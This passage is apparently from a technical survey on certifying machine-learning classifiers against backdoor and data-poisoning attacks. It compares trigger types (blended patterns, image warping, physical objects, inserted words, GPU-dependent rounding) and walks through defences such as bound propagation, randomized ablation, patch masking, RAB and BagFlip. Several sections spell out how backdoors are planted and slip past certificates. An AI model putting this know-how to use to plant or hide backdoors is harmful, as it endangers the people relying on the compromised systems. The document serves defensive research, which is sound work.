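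On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, the classifier gave the attacker's label to over 99% of images with their own trigger. When the trigger was made for another image, it still labelled between 88.16% and 96.80% of images correctly. Salem and colleagues describe these triggers as patterns scattered across the image, unlike their own square patches. Scattering doesn't affect whether a triggered image lies in F_s. If the mask covers at most s features, the set contains the image with either its own trigger or a borrowed one, so a certificate has to cover both.

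## Triggers that change most of the input, its meaning or nothing in it

A larger s lets F_s cover more triggers but makes every proof harder. Once s reaches the number of features, F_s contains every possible input. Some triggers require an s close to that limit because they slightly alter the whole image. Others leave no clean original to count changes from, and some don't change the input at all.

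### Faint patterns over the whole image

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a pattern into photographs of faces:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

Here k is the pattern, such as a cartoon or random noise, and α sets how strongly it shows. With about 600,000 training images, 115 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%.

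Each feature changes by α(k − x), which is zero only where the pattern k equals the image x. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) uses random noise as the pattern, with α = 0.2. On a CIFAR-10 photograph with 256 levels per feature, rounding cancels the change only where the noise is within two levels of the image. If the noise is evenly distributed, this happens in at most 2% of features, so the trigger alters roughly 3,000 of the 3,072.

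No feature changes by more than 0.2, so an L∞ ball of radius 0.2 contains every such image. But this radius is about 25 times the 2/255 that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

An L2 ball also has to be large to contain a blended trigger. On one of the four photo datasets tested in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), a blended trigger had an L2 size of 13.8, compared with 6.94 for a small patch. A ball of radius 13.8 also contains every image with up to 190 features changed at will, since √190 is about 13.8. Certificates based on random noise, such as those in *Cert-SSBD* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), use L2 balls, but the triggers in Weber and colleagues' tests of RAB had a size of only 0.1.

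BagFlip rounds MNIST pixels to black or white, which can bring a faint trigger back into F_s. At α = 0.2, a black pixel rises to at most 0.2 and a white one falls to no less than 0.8, so both round back to their original values. Only pixels that start between 0.375 and 0.625 can cross the midpoint, and handwritten digits have few of those. An attacker can counter this by raising α. Chen and colleagues suggest a small α for the poisoned examples, which someone might inspect, and a larger one at test time, because the success rate rises with α.

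Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, gave each image its own faint pattern as a trigger. They trained one network to hide a short string, such as the name of the target label, in an image as noise that depends on the image, and another to read the string back. The attacker adds such images to the training set with the target label and needs no other control over training. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of images from a 200-class part of ImageNet and on all the faces in a second dataset. Noise made for a different image worked on only 23.3% of the ImageNet images but on 98.1% of the faces, possibly because faces are so similar.

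These patterns are hard to see but not small. Li and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.2 decibels on ImageNet, which corresponds to a mean squared change of about 0.0019 per feature, or an L2 size of about 17 over 150,528 features. The plainly visible 20×20 patch they used for comparison has an L2 size of about 20 by the same calculation. The largest change to any one feature was 83 of 255 levels, so these images lie outside a small L∞ ball as well as a small L2 ball.

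Some faint triggers do lie in F_s. Li and colleagues use the name "Blended Attack" for the same 20×20 patch made nearly transparent, which changes at most 400 pixels and has an L2 size of about 2. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes another trigger, SIBA, as very sparse and imperceptible. SIBA scores 0.99 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1.

An attack can also fall outside the set in training but inside it at test time. One clean-label attack in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* poisons training images with both a smooth pattern across each whole image and a 3×3 patch, then uses only the patch at test time. The test input is in F_9, counting pixels. BagFlip's limit on each training example excludes the poisoned images for any small s, whereas PECAN allows them.

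### Small movements of the image

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a trigger that adds nothing to the picture and only bends it. The attacker prepares the bend once and applies it to every image:

1. Lay a 4×4 grid of points over the image and give each point a random arrow.
2. Scale the arrows so that their average size matches a chosen strength.
3. Interpolate between the points to get a smoothly varying arrow for every pixel.
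4. Give each pixel the colour found at the tip of its arrow, averaging neighbouring pixels if the tip falls between them.

At the strength used, most arrows are shorter than a pixel. How much the pixel values change depends on the picture. In a patch of even blue sky, nothing changes. At a sharp edge between black and white, a shift of half a pixel turns the border pixels grey, changing each by half the full range. The extreme case is an image of black and white stripes one pixel wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel swaps every black pixel with a white one, so a 28×28 image ends up at the largest possible L2 distance, 28, while looking much the same.

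Real photographs are less extreme. Tajalli and colleagues measured an L2 size of 4.94 for WaNet and 4.99 for a patch on one dataset, and 2.94 and 6.94 on another. On the first dataset, WaNet's L1 distance, the sum of all the absolute changes, was 317, compared with 58 for the patch. These figures give a lower bound on s, because an image that differs in k features has an L1 distance of at most √k times its L2 distance. To contain all the warped images, s must be at least (317/4.94)², or about 4,100. For the patch, the lower bound is 135.

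So F_s is useless for describing warping, but a warp is no larger than a patch in L2 distance. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) accordingly groups WaNet with the attacks it describes by L2 distance between pixels. An L2 ball still describes warping poorly, since a radius of 4.94 also allows any change to 24 features. A more natural set would contain every image produced by moving each pixel's sampling point by at most some distance m. With m equal to one pixel, that set includes the shifted stripes, which an L2 ball of radius 5 misses.

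The warping attack worked on 98.8% to 99.9% of images across four datasets. Nguyen and Tran explained to 40 people how each attack worked, then asked them to pick out altered traffic signs. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones, compared with 1.4% of the blended ones. The warping attack also worked on 96% of 50 images that were shown on a screen and photographed with a phone.

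In WaNet, Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who controls training, and they needed this control to make the network learn the warp itself. Their first networks had learned small pixel-level side effects of the warping, so a few scattered pixels could set off the backdoor. To prevent this, they warped another 20% of the training images in other random ways and kept the correct labels. Without that step, a WaNet network has weaknesses inside a fairly small F_s, even though the intended trigger lies far outside it.

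Tao and colleagues also describe attacks that apply an Instagram filter or make a photograph look as if it was taken at sunrise. A filter can change every pixel by a large amount that varies between pictures, so a small L2 ball does not cover these changes either.

### Objects, accessories and ordinary inputs

Chen and colleagues also used glasses as a trigger. They pasted the same pair onto faces in the training set, and with medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 90%. Pasted glasses change only the pixels they cover, so the image lies in F_s, where s is the number of those pixels. But when someone puts on a real pair, the camera takes a new photograph. The head has moved, the light may have changed, and there is no matching photograph without glasses to compare it with.

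In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues call such triggers semantic because they fit naturally into the scene. In their face-recognition tests, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with sunglasses, 72% with a tattoo and nearly always with a mask. Retraining the networks with their defence reduced all three rates to 5% or less, but accuracy on clean faces in the sunglasses test fell from 93% to 72%.

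In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted a backdoor that made a classifier label photographs containing a toy Android figure as "hen". They also made a sentiment classifier rate any film review that mentions the director Ed Wood as positive. This attack worked 98% of the time, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%. Reviewers can trigger the backdoor without knowing it exists.

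They accept that a network certified against small input changes also resists any backdoor that works through such changes. But they argue that certificates based on L0, L1 or L2 distance can't stop semantic or physical triggers, and that an attacker can evade a certificate by using a different measure of distance. They add that some small changes should change the label, such as a horizontal line that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7.

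The last objection, like the earlier example of a 4 turned into a 9, limits certified accuracy. If a stroke of eight pixels turns a particular 1 into a 7, a network that reads both images correctly can't have a certificate for F_8 on either, and can have one for F_4 on at most one of them. An image with half the stroke differs from each in four pixels, so if both had F_4 certificates, the network would have to label it both 1 and 7. Certificates that exist remain true, but no method can certify every correctly read digit once s reaches half the distance between real examples of different digits.

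The objection about semantic triggers is right for certificates that cover only changes to the test input, but weaker against certificates that cover the training data. Nobody alters an Ed Wood review at test time, so x′ = x, and the backdoor condition reduces to the one for trigger-less poisoning, A(D′, x) = A(D, x). If the attacker changed only the data and stayed within the certified radius, the review gets the same label that a cleanly trained network would have given it. The same holds for a photograph of someone in sunglasses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack falls outside this guarantee because their attacker tampers with the code that computes the network's errors during training, rather than with the data, so the defender is no longer running the procedure A that the proof covers.

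### Replaced words, inserted words and rewritten sentences

When each word of a text is one feature, F_s covers word replacements. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made their training examples by overwriting part of a review with the name "Ed Wood". If the name replaces two words, the result lies in F_2.

Inserting a word is different because it shifts every later word by one position. In an example from *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker inserts "sudo" after the 13th word of a 37-word comment. "Sudo" takes the 14th position, the old 14th word moves to the 15th, and so on up to a new 38th position. The two texts differ in 25 positions, although only one word was added. The same insertion would have changed one position at the end of the comment and nearly all of them at the beginning.

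Edit distance fits better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, so the altered comment is one edit from the original. Some defences avoid the shift by assigning each word to a group based on the word itself, not its position.

A short insertion can change a model's output even without a backdoor. Tao and colleagues found that adding the word "tomatoes" flipped an unpoisoned sentiment classifier's predictions on 90% of test reviews. A certificate that covers only the training data would not have protected against this.

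Style and syntax triggers have no fixed words. The attacker might rewrite each sentence in a certain grammatical form or in the style of a certain kind of text, and the network learns to react to that form. In Zeng and colleagues' example, the attacker adds four sentences that all begin the same way to a comment, 27 words in total. The added words would be different for another comment. A complete rewrite can replace nearly every word, so s and the edit distance both approach the length of the text. The ideal set would contain every text with the same meaning, but nobody can list that set or describe it by a simple distance. Zeng and colleagues therefore look for such backdoors in the network's weights.

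### The machine as the trigger

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that depends on which graphics processor (GPU) runs the network. The same image, chosen by the attacker, gets one label on one GPU and a different label on another. A company could test the network on its development machines, see the right answer, and get the wrong one in production. The attacker has to supply the network or tamper with it before the company installs it.

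The attack exploits rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of the sum, and different GPUs use different orders. In one calculation whose exact answer is 1, an Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. Differences this small rarely change the label a model predicts.

The attacker alternates two steps to make the two GPUs give different labels to the chosen image. The first adjusts the weights until the network's two highest label scores for that image are almost tied, with penalties for changing the original label and for moving the weights far. The second creates 256 slight variants of the network, half by reordering weights in a way that would make no difference in exact arithmetic and half by flipping five bits in the weights. The attacker then looks for a variant on which the GPUs give different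 labels, and discards any that keeps less than 95% of the original performance.

Möller and colleagues tried this with five GPU set-ups and three image classifiers, 100 times for each pair of GPUs. Success rates were generally 94% or higher, and the altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The exception was an A100 paired with a virtualised A100, because the two produced bit-identical results on one of the classifiers and so there was no difference to exploit. When the attacker wanted the wrong label on one GPU and the right one on all the others, most success rates were still above 90%, though for one classifier they fell to between 64% and 69% on three of the GPUs. The attack worked more than half the time for up to four chosen images and became ineffective beyond that.

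They tested four countermeasures:

- Adding noise to the input had little effect up to about 1,000 times the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, but larger noise quickly disabled the backdoor.
- Processing several copies of the image together left some backdoors intact and removed others almost completely.
- Running the network at mixed numerical precision reduced the success rate to between 10% and 25%.
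- A single step of further training on clean data reduced it to 5.98% for one classifier and below 0.4% for the other two.

They recommend further training, which probably works because even a slight change to the weights breaks the near-tie. The traffic-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues is much harder to repair, since its effect survived retraining.

The unchanged image lies in every F_s, including F_0, but the robustness condition still doesn't cover the attack. The condition assumes that A(D, x) is a single label, and here the label also depends on the machine. Strictly, a certificate computed on one GPU applies only to that GPU. A defence that abstains without a certificate might still help, because the chosen image is so close to a tie between labels that freely changing one pixel would probably flip its label. That would rule out an F_1 certificate, so the defence would abstain. Möller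 and colleagues did not include certificates among their countermeasures, so this is untested.

### Which set covers which trigger

In the table, "covers" means that the set contains the triggered input at some size smaller than the whole input space, whether or not anyone can compute a certificate of that size. The L2 sizes assume features between 0 and 1 and come from images of different resolutions, so they are only roughly comparable.

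| Trigger | Features changed | Size in L2 | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, greyscale | 1 | up to 1 | F_s and an L2 ball |
| 5×5 patch, greyscale | up to 25 | up to 5 | F_s and an L2 ball |
| Eight chosen malware features | 8, or more with side effects | depends on scaling | F_s |
| Nearly transparent 20×20 patch, colour | up to 400 pixels | about 2 | F_s and an L2 ball |
| Pattern blended over the whole image | nearly all | 13.8 on one dataset | L2 ball |
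| Sample-specific invisible pattern | nearly all | about 17 on ImageNet | L2 ball |
| Warping (WaNet) | at least 4,100 on one dataset | 2.94 and 4.94 on two datasets | L2 ball |
| Colour filter or repainting | most or all | varies, often large | neither |
| Real object or accessory in the scene | no original to compare | no original to compare | neither |
| Name in an ordinary review | none | 0 | neither; needs a certificate for the training data |
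| s replaced words | s words | depends on the encoding | F_s |
| One inserted word | every later position | depends on the encoding | neither, unless near the end |
| Style or syntax | up to all words | no fixed size | neither |
| Choice of GPU | none | 0 | neither |

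## Certifying one trained model against every trigger in the set

After training, the network is fixed, and the defender can ask the narrower question of whether it gives the same label to every input in F_s(x). Proving that it does requires finding the worst of those inputs, or something at least as bad, without listing them all.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Take a malware detector with yes-or-no features. It adds up the weights of the features a program has, adds a constant, and answers "malicious" if the total is above zero. The margin is the distance from that total to zero. Flipping a feature moves the total by the feature's weight, whatever else the attacker flips. The worst attack with s flips therefore uses the s flips that each reduce the margin most, and the label is safe exactly when

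margin > ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_s

where ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the losses that single flips can cause, largest first.

Suppose the margin is 3.0 and the largest losses from single flips are 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9. Two flips remove at most 2.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5, so the prediction is certified for F_2. The three largest losses add up to 3.4, which lowers the margin to −0.4. Those three flips are a working trigger, so no method could certify the prediction for F_3.

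If features can take more than two values, each loss is the largest drop that any allowed value can cause. For a colour pixel, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen add up the worst drops of its three channels. With more than two labels, the defender runs the test against each rival label, using the difference between the two labels' scores as the margin.

### Carrying the bounds through a network

A neural network usually puts a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between its linear layers. Losses then stop adding up, because one flip can switch off a neuron that another flip would have affected. Bound propagation gives up on the exact worst case and works out a range for every neuron, layer by layer. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), each input to a layer has a range with midpoint μ and half-width ρ. A neuron with weights w and constant b then has

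midpoint = w·μ + b  half-width = |w|·ρ

where |w| is w with all minus signs removed. The ReLU is applied to both ends of the range. If the margin's range at the output lies entirely above zero, the proof is complete.

For F_s, the smallest box around the set is the whole input space, so the first layer needs separate treatment. The defender can use the linear rule there, counting only the s largest losses for each neuron. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give a toy network with three inputs, two of which the attacker may change. Bounds based on this rule put its output between 0.05 and 31.15, which proves that the output is never negative. Starting from the box gives bounds of −1 and 32, which don't rule out a negative output.

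Intervals lose information in later layers. Suppose two hidden neurons each copy a different black pixel, and the margin is 1.5 minus their sum. An attacker who can whiten one pixel can lower the margin only to 0.5. But the intervals give each neuron a range of 0 to 1 without recording that only one can reach 1 at a time, so the computed lower bound on the margin is −0.5.

CROWN, a method based on linear bounds, avoids this mistake by writing the margin in terms of the original pixels and applying the linear rule at the end. Its bounds are loose when a ReLU may be on or off depending on the attack, because CROWN has to enclose the ReLU's bend between straight lines, and this looseness builds up from layer to layer. CROWN-IBP, introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), compromises by using intervals, which are quick to compute, for the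 hidden neurons and linear bounds for the final margin.

Even linear bounds can be very loose. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested theirs against changes to a single pixel, on predictions that an exact verifier had already shown to be robust. The bounds proved robustness for 94 of 97 predictions on one MNIST network, 0 of 94 on another, and 0 of 61 on a CIFAR-10 network.

Training for the bounds helps a lot. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images but does nothing to keep the ranges narrow. Certified training adds a penalty based on the computed worst case, which pushes the weights towards values that give tight bounds. *Position* (2025) treats this penalty as a requirement for such methods, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading ones are built on IBP. Zhang and colleagues train their networks with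 CROWN-IBP whenever they certify with it.

This training lowers accuracy, though, and leaves some cases unresolved. One CIFAR-10 network in the CROWN-IBP paper, trained against L∞ changes of up to 2.2/255, got 26.19% of clean images wrong. Its error rose to 40.28% under attack, and 50.53% of images had no proof of a correct answer. For about a tenth of the images, the attack failed to cause an error but no proof ruled one out.

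A defender with more computing time can split F_s into pieces and bound each one. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes each piece by a group of pixels and the minimum number of changes that must fall inside it. If the bounds fail on a piece, the program shrinks the group or fixes one more changed pixel, and it passes the last unresolved cases to an exact solver. With five changed pixels, it verified 641 of 740 cases on 11 small networks for MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, while the best earlier tool verified 375. The 740 cases exclude images for which an attack was already known. Of all 1,100 pairs of network and image, it verified about 58%. The networks had at most 4,504 neurons, far fewer than the models people deploy.

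### Voting over randomly kept features

Another approach treats the network as a black box and takes a vote over its predictions. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) keeps k randomly chosen features of the input and replaces the rest with a marker for "missing". A network trained on such incomplete inputs labels many of these random copies, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

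If a copy contains none of the s features that the attacker changed, it is identical to the copy of the clean input with the same features kept. The chance of this is

C(d − s, k) / C(d, k)

where d is the number of features. For an MNIST image with d = 784, k = 20 and s = 16, it is about 0.66. The attacker can therefore influence at most 34% of the copies.

Let p be the share of all possible copies that vote for the winning label on the clean input. In the worst case, every copy the attacker can influence voted for that label before and votes against it afterwards, which leaves p − 0.34. The label still has a majority if

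p > 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.84

A smaller share can be enough if the other votes are scattered. If the winner has 75% and the runner-up 5%, the attacker can bring them no closer than about 41% and 39%, so the winner still leads. The same bounds hold in reverse, so the argument also works if the defender starts from the altered input.

There are too many possible copies to run them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate p from 10,000 random ones. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence, and it applies to the vote, not to the underlying network on a complete image.

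Getting 84% of the votes is hard when each copy keeps only 20 pixels. At k = 20, the vote classified 90.29% of MNIST digits correctly, and the median certificate covered three changed pixels. Keeping more pixels makes each copy easier to classify but more likely to include a changed pixel. The best setting, k = 45, raised accuracy to 96.72% and the median certificate to eight pixels. The formula limits certificates at that setting to 11 pixels, even with a unanimous vote.

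On ImageNet, the best median was 16 pixels, with 61% accuracy, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. Later work has tightened the analysis, but Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) point out in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* that such certificates still do not cover changes to the training data.

### Using the shape of a patch

A defender who knows that the trigger is a square patch can check every possible position and so give a guarantee with no sampling error. A 4×4 patch has only 625 positions on an MNIST digit, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of positions grows only in proportion to the number of pixels once the shape is fixed.

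Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, use a network whose local features each depend on a small window of the image, 33 pixels wide in their experiments. A patch p pixels wide can then affect a block of local features at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / t⌉

features wide, where r is the width of the window and t is the step from one window to the next. For a 32-pixel patch and a step of 8 pixels, w is 8. The defence then works as follows:

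1. Compute the local features and the network's ordinary prediction.
2. Blank out a w×w block of local features and predict from the rest. Repeat this for every position of the block.
3. Raise an alert if any of these predictions differs from the ordinary one and has a confidence above a threshold τ.
4. Otherwise, return the ordinary prediction.

To certify a clean image, Xiang and Mittal check that every masked prediction gives the correct label with confidence above τ. Wherever the attacker then puts a patch, one of the masks hides every local feature the patch touches. The prediction under that mask is the same as on the clean image, so it still gives the correct label with confidence above τ. If the patch has changed the unmasked prediction, the two predictions disagree and the defence raises an alert.

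The argument depends on the pixels being next to each other. With the numbers above, a 224×224 image has 24 × 24 = 576 local features. A 32×32 patch contains 1,024 pixels but affects at most 64 of these features. An attacker who can scatter the changes needs only 25 well-placed pixels to affect all 576, so a mask that covered every affected feature would hide the whole image.

With τ = 0.5, PatchGuard++ certified 39.0% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels. Randomized ablation certified a median of only 16 pixels on the same dataset, but those pixels can be anywhere in the image, and its certificate guarantees more than an alert.

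### Recovering the label or raising an alert

PatchGuard++ offers certified detection, which guarantees that the defence either returns the correct label or raises an alert. Certified recovery requires the correct label every time, so only recovery satisfies A(D, x′) = A(D, x), the condition for evasion attacks. Under detection, an attacker can still trigger alerts at will, and a person or another system has to handle them. This may be acceptable for a car that can hand control back to its driver, which is Xiang and Mittal's example, but less so for a spam filter.

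Masks can also recover the correct label if the defence uses them in pairs. Suppose a clean image keeps its label under every pair of masks. After an attack, the mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, and adding any second mask doesn't change it. A mask that misses the patch may give a wrong label, but adding the mask that hides the patch corrects it. The defence can therefore return the first-mask label that doesn't change under any second mask.

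According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), masking has overtaken the older approach of voting over partial views of the image. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) give ImageNet figures for the voting method VOT and for two that use masks, PatchCURE and their own MRCert.

| Defence | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16×16 patch | Certified, 32×32 patch |
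|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ (2021) | detection | 60.9% | not reported | 39.0% (patch of 2% of the image) |
| VOT | recovery | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% |
| PatchCURE | recovery | about 81.5% | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | recovery | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% |

A 32×32 patch also covers about 2% of the image, so the figures are comparable in patch size. The best certified figure in the table rose from 39.0% in 2021 to 53.4% in 2026, even though the guarantee became stricter. A person would notice such a patch immediately, but the certificate still fails for nearly half of all images.

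MRCert's figures are lower, but it can certify some images that already contain a patch, which a deployed system may receive. The pairs-of-masks check starts from a clean image. If a patch has already fooled the underlying network, the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, the predictions disagree, and the check fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCURE can therefore never certify such an image. MRCert uses up to four masks at a time and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the ImageNet images on which a real 16×16 attack had fooled the network.

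They also warn that an attacked image can be certified with a wrong label if the defence would have mislabelled the clean image too.

### Whether a certified model can still have a backdoor

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov are right that certifying a network on a single input also stops backdoors triggered by small changes to that input. A recovery certificate for F_s(x) rules out every trigger of up to s features, no matter who trained the network, because the proof uses only the trained weights.

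But no one certifies a whole model, because each proof covers only one input, and even the best results above leave a large share of inputs uncertified. Poisoning can also do damage that cannot be seen from the certificate, as with the malware detector that had a margin of 3.0.

Suppose the largest loss, 1.4, comes from adding a feature that the program lacks and that counts towards "harmless". Poisoned training examples strengthen this feature until adding it lowers the margin by 3.1. The program still gets the right label with the same margin, but one flip now changes the answer, so the attacker has planted an ordinary backdoor and the certificate for F_2 no longer holds. A defence that abstains without a certificate will avoid the wrong label, but it will also stop giving an answer for this program.

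Poisoning could instead subtract 0.6 from the weight of each of ten features that the program has. The total drops from 3.0 to −3.0, and the detector calls the program harmless before anyone adds a trigger. If no two flips can raise the total by 3.0, the same test gives this wrong answer a valid certificate for F_2.

The second kind of failure probably accounts for the 6.64% of altered malware that got past CROWN-IBP in Zhang and colleagues' poisoning test. If those certificates were sound, the same network also classified the unaltered versions of these programs as harmless, either because of the poisoning or through ordinary error.

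Certified training may make a small trigger harder to plant, because it penalises any answer that depends on a few features. I do not expect it to stop poisoned examples from changing how the network labels ordinary inputs, because the penalty does not compare the network with one trained on clean data.

A defender can still rule out some triggers by certifying clean test images. If a trigger of s features works on every image, no image outside the attacker's target class can have a valid certificate for F_s, so one such certificate rules out any trigger of this kind. A lack of certificates is much weaker evidence that a trigger exists, because loose bounds also fail on networks that nobody has tampered with.

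## Certifying with random noise in training and at test time

To rule out damage from poisoning as well, a certificate has to cover the whole procedure A(D, x), including training. Randomized smoothing can do this if the defender treats the training set and the test input as one long input. The defender randomly alters both, trains a network on the altered training set and uses it to classify the altered test input. After repeating this many times, the defender returns the most common label.

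The method works because noise makes clean and attacked data hard to tell apart. Suppose the noise flips each black-and-white pixel with 10% probability. If the attacker turns a black pixel white, it comes out white in 90% of the noisy copies instead of 10%. But both versions can produce the same copies, and training on a given copy gives the same network whichever version it came from. The attacker can only change how often each copy turns up, which limits how far they can shift the vote.

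### Flipping every value

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to 100 training images of the digits 1 and 7. The training images, their labels and the test image contain 79,284 values in total. Each pixel is black or white, and each label is 1 or 7. The noise flips each value with a probability of 0.1. The certificate covers attacks that change up to a certain total number of these values, wherever they are.

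With 10,000 networks, the method certified correct labels for 36% of test images against any two changes. That covers an attacker who alters one pixel in one training image and one pixel in the test image. If the attacker also changes the training image's label, the total is three, which the 36% figure doesn't cover.

Three changes could not be certified at these settings, even with a unanimous vote, because the defender only samples the possible outcomes. At the chosen confidence level, up to 0.14% of outcomes might still lead to another label. With noise added, three given values all match the attacker's choice in 0.1³ = 0.1% of outcomes on clean data, but in 0.9³ = 72.9% on the attacked data. If the unseen 0.14% includes these outcomes, the attacker wins the vote.

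Wang and colleagues concluded that the approach is feasible in theory but has limited effectiveness.

### Gaussian noise and a weaker promise

RAB, also from 2020, adds Gaussian noise to every feature of every training image. This noise follows a bell curve, and its standard deviation σ sets its strength. Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 networks this way for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. If the winning label has a vote share of at least p_A and the runner-up at most p_B, the prediction holds for all planted patterns that satisfy

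√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_r‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

With two labels and 1,000 networks, even a unanimous vote shows with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is above 99.3%. For σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is then about 1.23, which is enough to cover a pattern of size 0.1, the size used in the RAB experiments, in up to 151 training images, but a pixel flipped from black to white in only one.

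In the notation used so far, RAB promises that for every D′ within this limit

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′)

The joint condition has A(D, x), the label of the clean input, on the right-hand side. RAB keeps the trigger on both sides, so it guarantees only that planting the pattern in the training data did not change the prediction for the triggered input. If the trigger alone fools a cleanly trained network, as it did in part of the malware attack described earlier, RAB can certify the wrong label.

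Weber and colleagues compare the backdoored network with one trained without the planted patterns but with any labels the attacker changed. They acknowledge that the system can still be vulnerable to label flipping, but the guarantee places no limit on the size of the test-time trigger, because both networks receive the same triggered input.

Their general theorem also covers joint attacks. If independent Gaussian noise of the same strength is added to the test input, the theorem would give the formula above with the square of the trigger's size added to the sum. For a trigger planted in 100 images and used at the same size at test time, this adds a 101st equal term and reduces the largest allowed pattern by about 0.5%. The stronger guarantee therefore seems to reduce the allowed size very little for this kind of attack, though Weber and colleagues warn that drawing independent test-time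 noise gives a less powerful bound.

RAB adds noise to the test input to improve accuracy, because networks trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones. Each network adds its own fixed noise pattern to every test image. The defender generates this pattern from a hash of the network's file, a short code computed from its contents. The pattern is fixed once the network is trained, so the proof can treat it as part of the network. On ImageNette, adding this noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

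In the main experiments, the networks started from pretrained weights and then trained on 0.1% of the training data, about 60 images for MNIST and about 50 for CIFAR-10. The results below are for the one-pixel trigger and count only triggered images that fooled an ordinary network.

| Dataset | RAB, correct | RAB, certified correct | Activation clustering, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 41.2% | 23.5% | 64.3% |
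| CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| ImageNette | 38.6% | 15.9% | 44.7% |

Activation clustering removes training examples that produce unusual activations in the network, but it provides no guarantee. RAB lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.7 points in these tests.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the most similar training examples. Weber and colleagues found a way to compute its vote under Gaussian noise exactly, so it needs no sampling. On a set of emails described by 57 features, the smoothed classifier certified between 33.3% and 41.7% of the triggered inputs that had fooled the ordinary version. On MNIST it certified at most 1.6%, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise digits.

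### BagFlip, step by step

BagFlip combines flipping noise with bagging, which trains each network on a small random sample of the data. It aims to certify the full joint condition, where F_s or FL_s limits the change to each example.

1. Draw k examples at random from the n training examples, allowing repeats.
2. Keep each feature of these examples and of the test input with probability ρ. Otherwise change it to one of its K other values, each with probability γ = (1 − ρ)/K. Under FL_s, treat the training labels in the same way.
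3. Train a network on the k altered examples and have it classify the altered test input.
4. Repeat with new random choices, usually for 1,000 networks, and return the majority label.
5. Compute a lower confidence bound p* on the winning label's true vote share.
6. For a given r, compute the lowest share that this label could have after an attack on r training examples and the test input. With two labels, the prediction is certified if this share is above one half.
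7. Find the largest r that passes by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

The sampling in step 1 keeps most poisoned examples out of most networks. With k = 100 and 1% of the data poisoned, about 37% of the samples contain no poisoned example. Bagging without noise has a hard limit at 0.69% poisoned data, where half of the samples contain a poisoned example and, in the worst case, all the networks trained on them change their vote. The noise raises this limit because a poisoned example with one changed pixel often looks the same as a noisy clean one.

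In step 6, one calculation for each r and s covers every attack of that size. This is because the bound depends only on how many examples and features the attacker changes, and the worst case is always an attacker who changes as many as allowed.

The calculation uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart. For each outcome, meaning one possible noisy training sample and noisy test input, the defender divides its probability under the clean data by its probability under the attacked data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with four outcomes:

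| Outcome | Probability, clean | Probability, attacked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₃ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| o₁ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| o₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| o₄ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose the winning label has a share of 0.95 on clean data. The defender does not know which outcomes produce that label, so they assume the arrangement that would hurt most. In that arrangement, the votes come first from the outcomes that the attack makes rarest:

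- o₃ supplies 0.4 of the clean votes, but only 0.1 after the attack.
- o₁ and o₂ have the same ratio, so the defender can treat them as one group. They supply 0.5 both before and after.
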